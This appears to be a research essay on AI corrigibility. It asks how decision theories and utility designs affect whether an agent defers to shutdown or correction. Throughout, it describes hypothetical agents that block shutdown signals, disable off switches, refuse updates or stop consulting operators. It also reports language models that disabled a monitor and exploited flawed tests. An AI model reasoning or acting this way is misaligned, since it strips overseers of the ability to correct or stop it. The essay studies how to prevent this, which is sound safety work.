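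Critics of the rule argue that discovering a new possibility can change how the old ones compare. If the agent favored EDT mainly because EDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, then learning that UDT recommends the same might reduce its confidence in EDT more than in CDT. The agent needs another rule to decide how much more, and the operators can correct that rule only if the agent is also willing to revise it.

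### Believing that one's own conclusion will be wrong

When programmers try to shut an agent down, they think its values will end up wrong even after it has taken their opinion into account. Arbital suggests looking for a way to make the agent believe this too. The agent would have to expect that any reasoning it did about its values would reach the wrong answer, expect people to do better, and conclude that it should shut down.

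The obstacle is that the agent treats the sight of programmers approaching the button as evidence, updates on it, and then trusts its new conclusion as much as it trusted the old one.

Yudkowsky thought a well-known decision problem had a suggestively similar structure. It comes from a story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He flees to Aleppo and dies there. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo. In the decision problem, Death reliably predicts which city you will choose and tells you that it will be the fatal one. Deciding on either city therefore gives you evidence that you should choose the other.

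Yudkowsky's *Death in Damascus* works through what different decision theories recommend. A simple version of CDT starts from how likely the agent thought it was to travel. If that was 0.01%, the agent is 99.99% sure that Damascus is the fatal city, so it flees and would pay $1 for a ticket that pays $11 if it survives. If it reconsiders, it goes back and forth forever. Choosing at random ends the loop, but the agent then thinks it has a 50% chance of surviving and still buys the ticket. EDT treats both cities as fatal and recommends the more comfortable one.

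An agent following UDT considers how Death decides whom to warn. Suppose Death gives a warning only if it will come true, and otherwise collects people without one. Each city has a 1% chance of a fatal accident on any given day. An agent that flees from Damascus to Aleppo when warned will die if there is an accident in either city. If the accident is in Aleppo, Death warns the agent and it flees there. If the accident is in Damascus, the agent gets no warning, because a warning would make it flee and survive. Its daily risk is about 2%. An agent that always stays in Damascus has a risk of 1%, so UDT recommends staying, even though an agent that has received the warning knows it will die there.

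An agent using UDT can therefore decide what to do without coming to distrust its reasoning, but that distrust is what designers hoped to borrow from the puzzle. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) proposes functional decision theory as a solution to such puzzles. An agent using this theory also asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome.

The original story also has no option that corresponds to shutting down. *Dicing with death* describes a version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed that comes closer. The traveller can pay a small fee to choose the city by a coin toss that Death can't predict. Paying cuts the chance of dying from about 1 to 1/2. Yet CDT seems to imply that the traveller shouldn't pay, because a traveller who is completely undecided already thinks each city has a 50% chance of being safe.

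An agent could make the same mistake about shutdown. Suppose it is evenly divided between U₂ and U₃, and believes that whichever it settles on will be wrong. Acting on the right function would score 100, acting on the wrong one 0, and shutting down 45. If the agent follows CDT, it expects 50 from either function and carries on. If it follows EDT, it expects 0 from either and shuts down. An agent that weighted the two theories' expected scores by its credence in each would shut down only if it gave EDT more than 10%. So believing that it will choose wrongly would make an agent defer only if it already had suitable views on decision theory.

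It is also hard to see how an agent could hold the belief. The traveller is always wrong because Death has predicted the choice, but nothing predicts which function the agent will settle on and then makes the other one correct. The agent would have to think that its own reasoning goes wrong every time, even when it takes this into account.

Philosophers call people in this position anti-experts. Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* retells an example in which a neurologist puts on a device that makes people wrong about whether their brain is in a certain state. Her brain is in that state if and only if she doesn't believe it is.

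*I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga, 2005) distinguishes being unreliable from being anti-reliable. An unreliable adviser, who names the right one of two decision theories half the time, is useless. An anti-reliable one, who names it only 5% of the time, is as useful as one who names it 95% of the time, because you can pick the other theory. The agent can't use its own final conclusion this way, because the other theory would then become its final conclusion. Egan and Elga prove limits on how mistaken anyone can reasonably think they are.

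Earl Conee, who devised the neurologist case, thought the neurologist should suspend judgement, which is the nearest thing to shutting down. Roy Sorensen objected that she would then be ignoring an obvious inference. If she suspends judgement, she knows that she doesn't hold the belief, and she also knows that it is true if she doesn't hold it, so she can infer that it is true. Sorensen concluded that a rational person should refuse to accept that she is an anti-expert, however strong the evidence. Raleigh argues that refusing isn't always possible, because with some unusual thoughts about her own state of mind, a person can work out by logic alone that she is an anti-expert.

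*Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise* (Bommarito, 2010) describes cases in which real people become more rational by considering themselves anti-experts. If Bommarito is right about people and Sorensen is right about ideal reasoners, designers could give this belief to a limited agent, but the agent might drop it as it became more capable.

An agent's belief that it is always wrong could last longer if it were about decision theories. If the belief is about what people want, the agent will see itself predict their choices correctly, which counts against the belief. No result shows that the agent was right about Newcomb's problem. The agent would defer for as long as it kept the belief. In Moral Newcomb, it would expect to lose one life by endorsing EDT, 8.8 by endorsing CDT, and at most 0.44 by obeying advisers who err 5% of the time. But no result could support the belief either, so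 the agent would hold it only because its designers put it there.

### Acting from an earlier standpoint

An updateless agent can learn as much as any other, but it still chooses its policy using the credences it started with, so learning doesn't reduce the weight it gives to its initial doubts.

Making the agent updateless doesn't make it defer, because learning usually looks better from its earlier standpoint. Before Yudkowsky's agent learned which function was correct, it scored staying on to find out at 90 and shutting down at 70. An updateless version would choose at the outset to stay on and find out.

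*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) gives an example in which an updateless agent learns as it should, and a variant in which it doesn't. People value either puppies or rainbows, and the designers give each possibility a probability of one half. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. The AI can tell which they value within three seconds of starting up. In the variant, people also care about what happens in the possible world where they have the other values. Demski calls such values nosy neighbours.

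| Policy | Expected value, ordinary values | Expected value, nosy values |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people don't value | 0 | 95 |

With ordinary values, the agent finds out what people want and makes it. With nosy values, it makes rainbows whatever it sees. If people value rainbows, they benefit from them in both the actual world and the other one, for a total of 200, and half of 200 is more than any other policy offers. Because the agent has kept its initial uncertainty, it makes rainbows even when it knows people want puppies.

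A commenter on the post argued that always making rainbows is correct if people don't mind which world the rainbows are in. Demski replied that this would be an avoidable catastrophe for people who turned out to love puppies, and proposed treating the hypotheses about human values like parties to a negotiation. The fallback is whatever an ordinary updating agent would do. The agent looks for policies that improve on the fallback for every hypothesis and picks the one with the largest product of gains. In the nosy case, no policy can do better under the puppy hypothesis without doing worse under the rainbow hypothesis, so the agent stays with the fallback and makes what people value.

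That stops the agent from ignoring people, but the fallback is the kind of agent that Yudkowsky's argument is about, one that listens to people only until it has finished learning. The method also fails if the hypotheses include exact opposites, because any change that is better under one is worse under the other. The product of gains is then zero for every policy, so the agent has no reason to choose a real improvement instead of the fallback.

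Starting credences can also stop an updateless agent from learning what situation it is in. Demski imagines a predictor who plays counterfactual mugging every week, always using the same toss of the same coin. Before the toss, a policy of paying $100 whenever asked was worth $4,950 a week, so an agent following UDT keeps paying. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000 because of a result it knows didn't happen.

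A strange hypothesis can have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent initially gives a 1% probability to being in a world of lizards who reward agents for refusing to pay. If the reward is more than about $490,000, the agent refuses on Earth too, even when there are clearly no lizards. One commenter pointed out that an ordinary agent might likewise give up apples because of a god who rewards people after death for not eating them. Demski answered that an ordinary agent can drop such a hypothesis when the evidence goes against it, while an updateless agent keeps acting on its starting probability.

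One roughly sketched compromise is for the agent to maximise the product of its final wealth after heads and its final wealth after tails. If it starts with $500 and the predictor comes five times, it pays twice, because the product is then $300 × $20,500, slightly more than if it paid three times.

An agent that applied this approach to its doubts about decision theory would always use its starting weights, for instance 15% for EDT and 85% for CDT. With those weights it would see the benefit of a book that settled the question, so it would read the book, act on the answer and stop consulting its operators. If the designers had chosen the starting weights badly, neither argument nor experience would change them.

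### Revising the earlier standpoint

Macé and colleagues call such an agent closed-minded if it also ignores possibilities it hadn't thought of at the start. Their alternative is open-minded updatelessness, in which an agent that discovers a new hypothesis revises its starting credences to what it now thinks they should have been if it had known of the hypothesis then. It then follows the policy that looks best under those revised credences, among the policies consistent with its past actions.

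They illustrate this with a driver called Alice in a game of chicken. The other driver predicts her policy perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if only the other driver swerves, −1 if only she does and −10 if they crash. She plans never to swerve, so she expects the other driver to give way. When the other driver doesn't, Alice realises she had missed the possibility that the driver is crazy and never swerves. If she decides she should have given this a probability of one half from the start, her original plan had an expected value of −5, and a plan to swerve if the other driver doesn't had an expected value of −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves, while a closed-minded Alice carries on and crashes if the other driver is crazy.

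Open-mindedness lets operators correct an agent whose designers left something out. Carey's faulty robot believed that a risky action was worth 2 + 52θ when the true formula was 2 − 52θ, and it treated every objection from the person as a mistake. If the robot were open-minded and someone told it about sign errors, it might decide that it should have given this one a starting probability of 10%. If the person, who errs 5% of the time, then advises against the risky action, the probability of a sign error rises to about 53%. The expected value of the risky action falls from 28 to about −12, so the robot takes the safe action, which is worth 1.

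The robot would still stop listening to her if it later checked the formula for itself. Open-mindedness lets people correct the agent for as long as they can think of things it hasn't. That may be a long time for an early system, but it may be a short time for a system that thinks faster than they do.

Open-mindedness also lets others exploit the agent. An ordinary driver who knows that Alice is open-minded can refuse to swerve to make her think of crazy drivers. She then swerves and gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both best from the corrected beginning and safe from this kind of exploitation, and they prefer the first. They add that an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded if open-mindedness took too much computing power, if it expected to acquire beliefs it doesn't now endorse, or if others would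 treat it better for having a fixed policy. An agent that learns about decision theory through philosophical argument could easily meet the second condition.

Demski defends open-mindedness with an example. Suppose an agent's designers know exactly what people value and how to build an updateless agent, but have only narrowed the right starting credences down to two candidates. The agent will be able to tell which is right. If it always acts on an even mixture of the two, the result could be catastrophic according to the right one, so the designers should want it to update on this question even though it is updateless about coin tosses. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which starting credences they endorse.

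Extending this to decision theories takes a further step, because updatelessness in Macé and colleagues' sense is a way of planning and needs a decision theory, such as EDT or functional decision theory, to evaluate the plans. If an agent learned of a better theory and revised only its credences, as it might on learning of a new kind of driver, it would go on evaluating plans in the old way.

A broader version would let the agent make any revision that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse, including a change of decision theory. The designers then have to specify what "maximally wise" means. Suppose an AI commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the start, and defines that version as one with its current hypotheses, principles for setting starting credences and view of what the world is made of. If it later rejects parts of Bayesian reasoning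 and stops thinking in terms of starting credences, its commitment will still refer to them, so it will have accidentally locked itself into Bayesianism.

An AI could lock in a decision theory in the same way. If it defines its wise self as one that follows the policy with the highest expected value, it excludes every theory that treats risk differently. Leaving "wise" undefined avoids this, but then the AI can't work out what it has committed to do.

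### What stays fixed

The agent must treat some part of each design as settled:

| Way of keeping the uncertainty | What the agent can't revise by learning |
|---|---|
| Make the question unanswerable | The weights on the candidates, and the belief that nothing bears on them |
| Set a minimum credence | The size of the minimum and the list of theories it covers |
| Add "none of the above" | What the agent does if every candidate is wrong |
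| Have the agent expect to be wrong | That expectation, and the decision theory it uses to act on it |
| Judge from an earlier standpoint | The starting credences |
| Negotiate between hypotheses | The fallback, and how the designers divide up the hypotheses |
| Revise the earlier standpoint | What counts as a discovery, or as wisdom |

Designers can have the agent learn about any of these, for instance by making it unsure how large its minimum credence should be. The agent then needs a further rule for handling that uncertainty, which leads back to the regress of rules about rules. It can also finish learning how large the minimum should be, as it could about EDT and CDT, and it will then stop asking people about that too.

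If designers leave the fixed part unchanged, they have to get it right the first time, because an agent with the wrong starting weights on EDT and CDT would use those weights to decide whether to let its operators correct them.

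## Deference that does not depend on uncertainty

A robot in the off-switch game waits for a person because her decision gives it information. Designers could instead make waiting valuable in itself, so that the robot would still defer after learning everything she could tell it. They would have to build this reason in from the start, but nothing the robot later learned about values or decision theories would remove it.

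### Putting deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, divides an agent's utility function into five terms and gives the earlier ones more weight:

1. Deference: +1 if the agent proposes its action and waits for approval, −1 if it acts without asking or switches itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
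4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how achievable a range of other goals would be.
5. The task: how well the agent does its job.

Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights are 73, 43, 42, 41 and 1. An agent that waits scores at least 73 − 42 − 41 − 10 = −20, even if it lies, has the greatest possible impact and gets the worst result on its task. An agent that doesn't wait scores at most −73 + 42 + 10 = −21.

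Nayebi's main theorem is about a one-round off-switch game in which the person and the AI each see part of the situation and the AI can send messages. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, then under every optimal policy the AI waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact to a minimum. It pursues the task only once it has met these conditions. This holds regardless of what each side knows or how often the person errs. In the file-deletion example, such an AI would ask about legacy code as well as modern code.

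The guarantee weakens if the agent has to learn the five terms from data. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation is then at most proportional to the errors in what it learns. With the weights above, which are barely large enough, an error of 0.01 points in the agent's estimate of its total utility allows a failure rate of up to 12%. Wider gaps between the weights would lower this limit.

Planning ahead creates a further difficulty, because a large weight on deference also makes future opportunities to defer more valuable. If the agent values each step at 90% of the one before, each point added to that weight raises the safety margin by 2 but raises the possible effect on later rewards by 18. If the agent values each step at 50% or more of the one before, larger weights alone can't satisfy the conditions of the proof, and Nayebi suggests capping the rewards.

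Nayebi doesn't compare decision theories, but the one-round result appears to hold under both EDT and CDT. With these weights, every outcome of waiting is better than every outcome of not waiting, so the agent prefers to wait however it calculates their probabilities.

The result need not hold under UDT. Suppose a predictor improves the task result from −10 to 10 in 99% of situations, but only for agents whose policy is to disable the switch and act without permission in the other 1%. On average, this policy loses about 1.9 points for deference and switch access but gains about 20 on the task, so an agent following UDT could adopt it. Nayebi's proof excludes this case by assuming that the agent's policy doesn't affect which situations it faces.

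The deference term could also make an agent defer about decision theory, one choice at a time. In Moral Newcomb, an agent certain of EDT would propose taking one box, and operators who favoured CDT could refuse. The agent would ask the operators even if a predictor filled the box only for agents that consulted nobody, because the lives at stake count only towards the fifth term.

### Priorities that no task can outweigh

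Nayebi calls this ranking lexicographic, meaning that a lower term matters only when the higher ones are tied. But the weights are finite, so the ranking holds only if the task's value stays within a limit. If the task could be worth anything from −1,000 to 1,000 points, an agent that expects a person to refuse a vital action could gain 2,000 points on the task by acting anyway, and lose at most 314 on the other four terms.

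*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that no finite bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction is always enough to make an agent obey. A bonus of 11 outweighs one task worth 10, but not two. An infinite bonus would make the agent useless. Infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5, so the agent couldn't tell a good result from a better one.

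Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, meaning that enough small gains add up to more than any large one. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one kind of value to outweigh any amount of another. Benavoli and colleagues represent them with a list of numbers that the agent compares in order. The first number is 1 if the agent follows the shutdown instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the value of its work. The agent therefore prefers (1, 3) to (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 5) to (1, 3).

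The value an agent places on being shut down has to depend on what the person says. Otherwise, the agent would try to cause its own shutdown if it valued being off, or prevent it if it valued being on. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, if preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task, an agent can avoid both faults in every task only if the value it places on shutting down changes with the instruction.

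Strict priorities work badly when the agent can't be sure of satisfying them. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot forbidden to kill might refuse to drive, since any journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think shutdown avoids most of this trouble because the instruction is clear. But an agent might still give up all useful work to halve a one-in-a-million chance of missing a shutdown signal.

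In their model, the robot's choice determines whether it obeys, so EDT and CDT should give the same first number. If a predictor had tampered with the shutdown signal, the theories might give slightly different probabilities of obeying, and that difference would outweigh everything at stake in the task.

Designers could also give strict priority to an instruction such as "use CDT". That instruction is less clear than "shut down", because causal decision theorists disagree about cases such as Death in Damascus. The agent would have to interpret the instruction, and its operators might not notice a mistake.

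### Accepting updates

Operators who can only approve or refuse actions would have to keep correcting the same mistake. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to turn almost any goal into one that lets operators change it.

In Hudson's example, a robot has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, but it can make a detour to press a button that disables such requests. Hudson first gives the robot a free way to refuse updates, including shutdown, so that it has no reason to pay for any other way of preventing them. The new goal then rewards each action as if the robot had refused, and adds a small bonus if it accepts. With invented values and a bonus of 0.5, the choices are:

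| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 1 | 10.5 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

The robot now goes directly and accepts shutdown. If designers had made refusal impossible under the original goal, it would have pressed the button to get 9 instead of 1. The bonus can be tiny because the robot no longer counts what it would lose by accepting.

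The robot receives this reward when it chooses, before the action takes effect, and tries to maximize only the reward for its current choice. A long-term plan can still influence that choice, because the reward includes a prediction of how well the original goal would be met in the long run.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would always stay the same even if the goal were guaranteed to survive updates sent through designated channels. The main theorem shows that the transformation produces a corrigible goal from any "basic" goal, meaning one under which having a particular goal has no value in itself. It also shows that, until the first update request, the agent serves the original goal as well as it would have without the transformation. This second result also requires that the same action have the same results whichever goal the agent has, apart from some chance that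 the goal persists.

In one gridworld experiment, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in about 90% of runs, roughly the share in which the tile signaled shutdown. Agents trained with the other methods did so in fewer than 10%. Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected this. Describing the transformed goal in the prompt reduced the rate at which they disabled the monitor from 73% to 1%, but they still exploited the tests about 92% of the time.

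A predictor can break the condition for the second guarantee. Suppose it fills the closed box in Moral Newcomb only if it expects the agent to refuse updates. An agent with the original goal refuses and probably finds ten doses. The transformed agent earns the same predicted value plus a bonus for accepting, so it accepts and probably finds the box empty. It remains corrigible but saves fewer lives. Hudson notes that when the condition fails, a goal may not be optimal by its own standard, and cites research on learning in Newcomb-like environments. Hudson also expects failures of the condition to favour corrigible agents in practice, because people will be more willing to cooperate with them.

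Hudson doesn't say whether the agent must follow EDT or CDT. Either should lead it to accept updates, because it knows both rewards before choosing and the reward for accepting is always higher. The theories could still disagree about the predictions behind those rewards. A system that learned from average results in past Newcomb problems would make the same predictions as EDT. The proof assumes that the agent chooses the best action in each state separately, so it doesn't cover an agent following UDT, which might refuse updates as a policy to influence predictors.

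Hudson's updates change the agent's values and discount rate, but designers could try using the same method to change its decision theory. The EDT agent that would give up lives to avoid reading a persuasive book might then accept conversion to CDT for any bonus above zero. Its reward for accepting would include the value it predicted for refusing, so the lives it expected to lose would no longer count against conversion. Someone would still have to prove that this works when an update changes how the agent makes predictions.

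### Futures the agent doesn't rank

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. *The Veto Variable* points out that this design does not require uncertainty about the agent's objectives.

It does need incomplete preferences, which means that for some pairs of options the agent prefers neither, and a small improvement to one doesn't change this. Someone may be unable to rank a career in nursing against one in teaching, even if the nursing job pays another $100 a year. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would have made her prefer nursing. Thornley's agent ranks two futures against each other when it is shut down at the same time in both, but never when the shutdown times differ.

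Suppose a medical AI will treat 10 patients if its operators shut it down tonight and 30 if they do so tomorrow. Blocking the shutdown signal would take the time needed to treat one patient, and would cut the chance of shutdown tonight from 90% to 10%:

| | Shut down tonight | Shut down tomorrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the signal | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Block the signal | 9 | 29 | 27 |

An agent that maximised the average would block the signal. Thornley's agent compares the options within each of the first two columns, where blocking always loses a patient, so it allows the signal. Learning more about what people want wouldn't change its choice unless what it learned made blocking better within a column.

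Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. You would be richer if you hadn't paid, whether or not you end up in jail, but not paying makes jail more likely. A defender of the design can reply that tax evaders prefer freedom to jail, while this agent has no preference between shutdown tonight and shutdown tomorrow. The agent therefore makes no mistake by its own preferences, although the people who wanted more patients treated are still worse off.

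In the training method that Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested in 2026, agents learn to choose each available lifespan equally often. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 101, such an agent averages 51 coins, though it could get 101 every time by always choosing the long game. Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax. Hudson adds that the design also doesn't fully ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain.

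An agent doesn't have to follow CDT to compare options column by column, though the method resembles the causal argument for taking both boxes. Its decision theory does affect the figures within each column. Suppose the medical AI also cares about patients treated by an exact copy in another hospital, which faces its own shutdown. Under EDT, blocking is evidence that the copy blocks too, which raises the copy's expected total from 12 patients to 27. Even if the first AI is shut down tonight, blocking is worth 9 + 27 = 36 and allowing only 10 + 12 = 22. Blocking is also better by 14 if shutdown comes tomorrow, so an agent following EDT would block the signal. Under CDT, the copy's choice is independent, so blocking still loses one patient. Designers could prevent the EDT agent from blocking by making it refuse to rank futures that differ in when any of its copies shuts down.

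An agent could likewise have no preference between futures in which people change its decision theory at different times. It would then have no reason to spend resources preventing a switch from EDT to CDT. It would also have no reason to seek advice, so it would keep taking one box until somebody changed its decision theory.

Designers could have the agent rank one option above another only when EDT and CDT agree, and consult people when the two theories disagree. The agent would then always consult people in Moral Newcomb, however confident it became in either theory. It needs the explicit rule to consult people because incomplete preferences alone would let it pick either option.

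Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences, but they mean the person's preferences. Companies often train language models by asking people which of two answers is better. Suppose one answer scores 8 for helpfulness and 2 for caution, and another scores 3 and 7. Someone who gives helpfulness a weight of 55% prefers the first answer, and at 45% she prefers the second. If her weights vary a little from day to day, her choices will look like mistakes, and a robot with no uncertainty will conclude that it shouldn't defer to her. If she can say that she can't rank the answers, her choices no longer give that false impression. In this design the robot obeys shutdown instructions regardless of what it knows, but its deference on ordinary tasks still depends on its uncertainty.

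### Deferring to people who are wrong

An agent that defers regardless of what it knows will also defer to people who are mistaken. Nayebi proves with two examples that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent. In the first, an action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the overseer approves everything. A corrigible agent asks for permission, tells the truth, receives approval and takes the harmful action. In the second, an agent is beneficial but not corrigible, because it disables its off switch and takes an action that is always beneficial.

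Nayebi recovers a guarantee of net benefit by assuming that the overseer refuses every action she expects to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average. The first assumption sets a low standard for choices about decision theory. Both options in Moral Newcomb save lives, so an overseer could approve either one and still meet that standard.

The loss from this kind of deference can be small when people are nearly always right, as in the off-switch game with a person who errs 5% of the time. But in Moral Newcomb with 1,000 correlated agents, an agent certain of EDT would expect to lose 440 lives by obeying advisers who err just as often. If its operators were firmly committed to CDT, it would expect to lose all 8,800. It would obey them anyway, and they might never discover the mistake, because the results wouldn't show which theory was right.

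*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that an agent with a good model of an imperfect person's preferences can serve her better than one that follows her literal instructions. Designers who insist on obedience give up that benefit in exchange for protection when the agent's model is wrong. That protection also depends on who gives the instructions. Hudson warns that people could use updates to turn an AI from a broadly beneficial goal towards their own interests, and suggests regulation or oversight bodies to control who may send updates and which updates they may send. An agent that accepted changes to its decision theory would need similar controls, because someone could install a theory they knew how to exploit.
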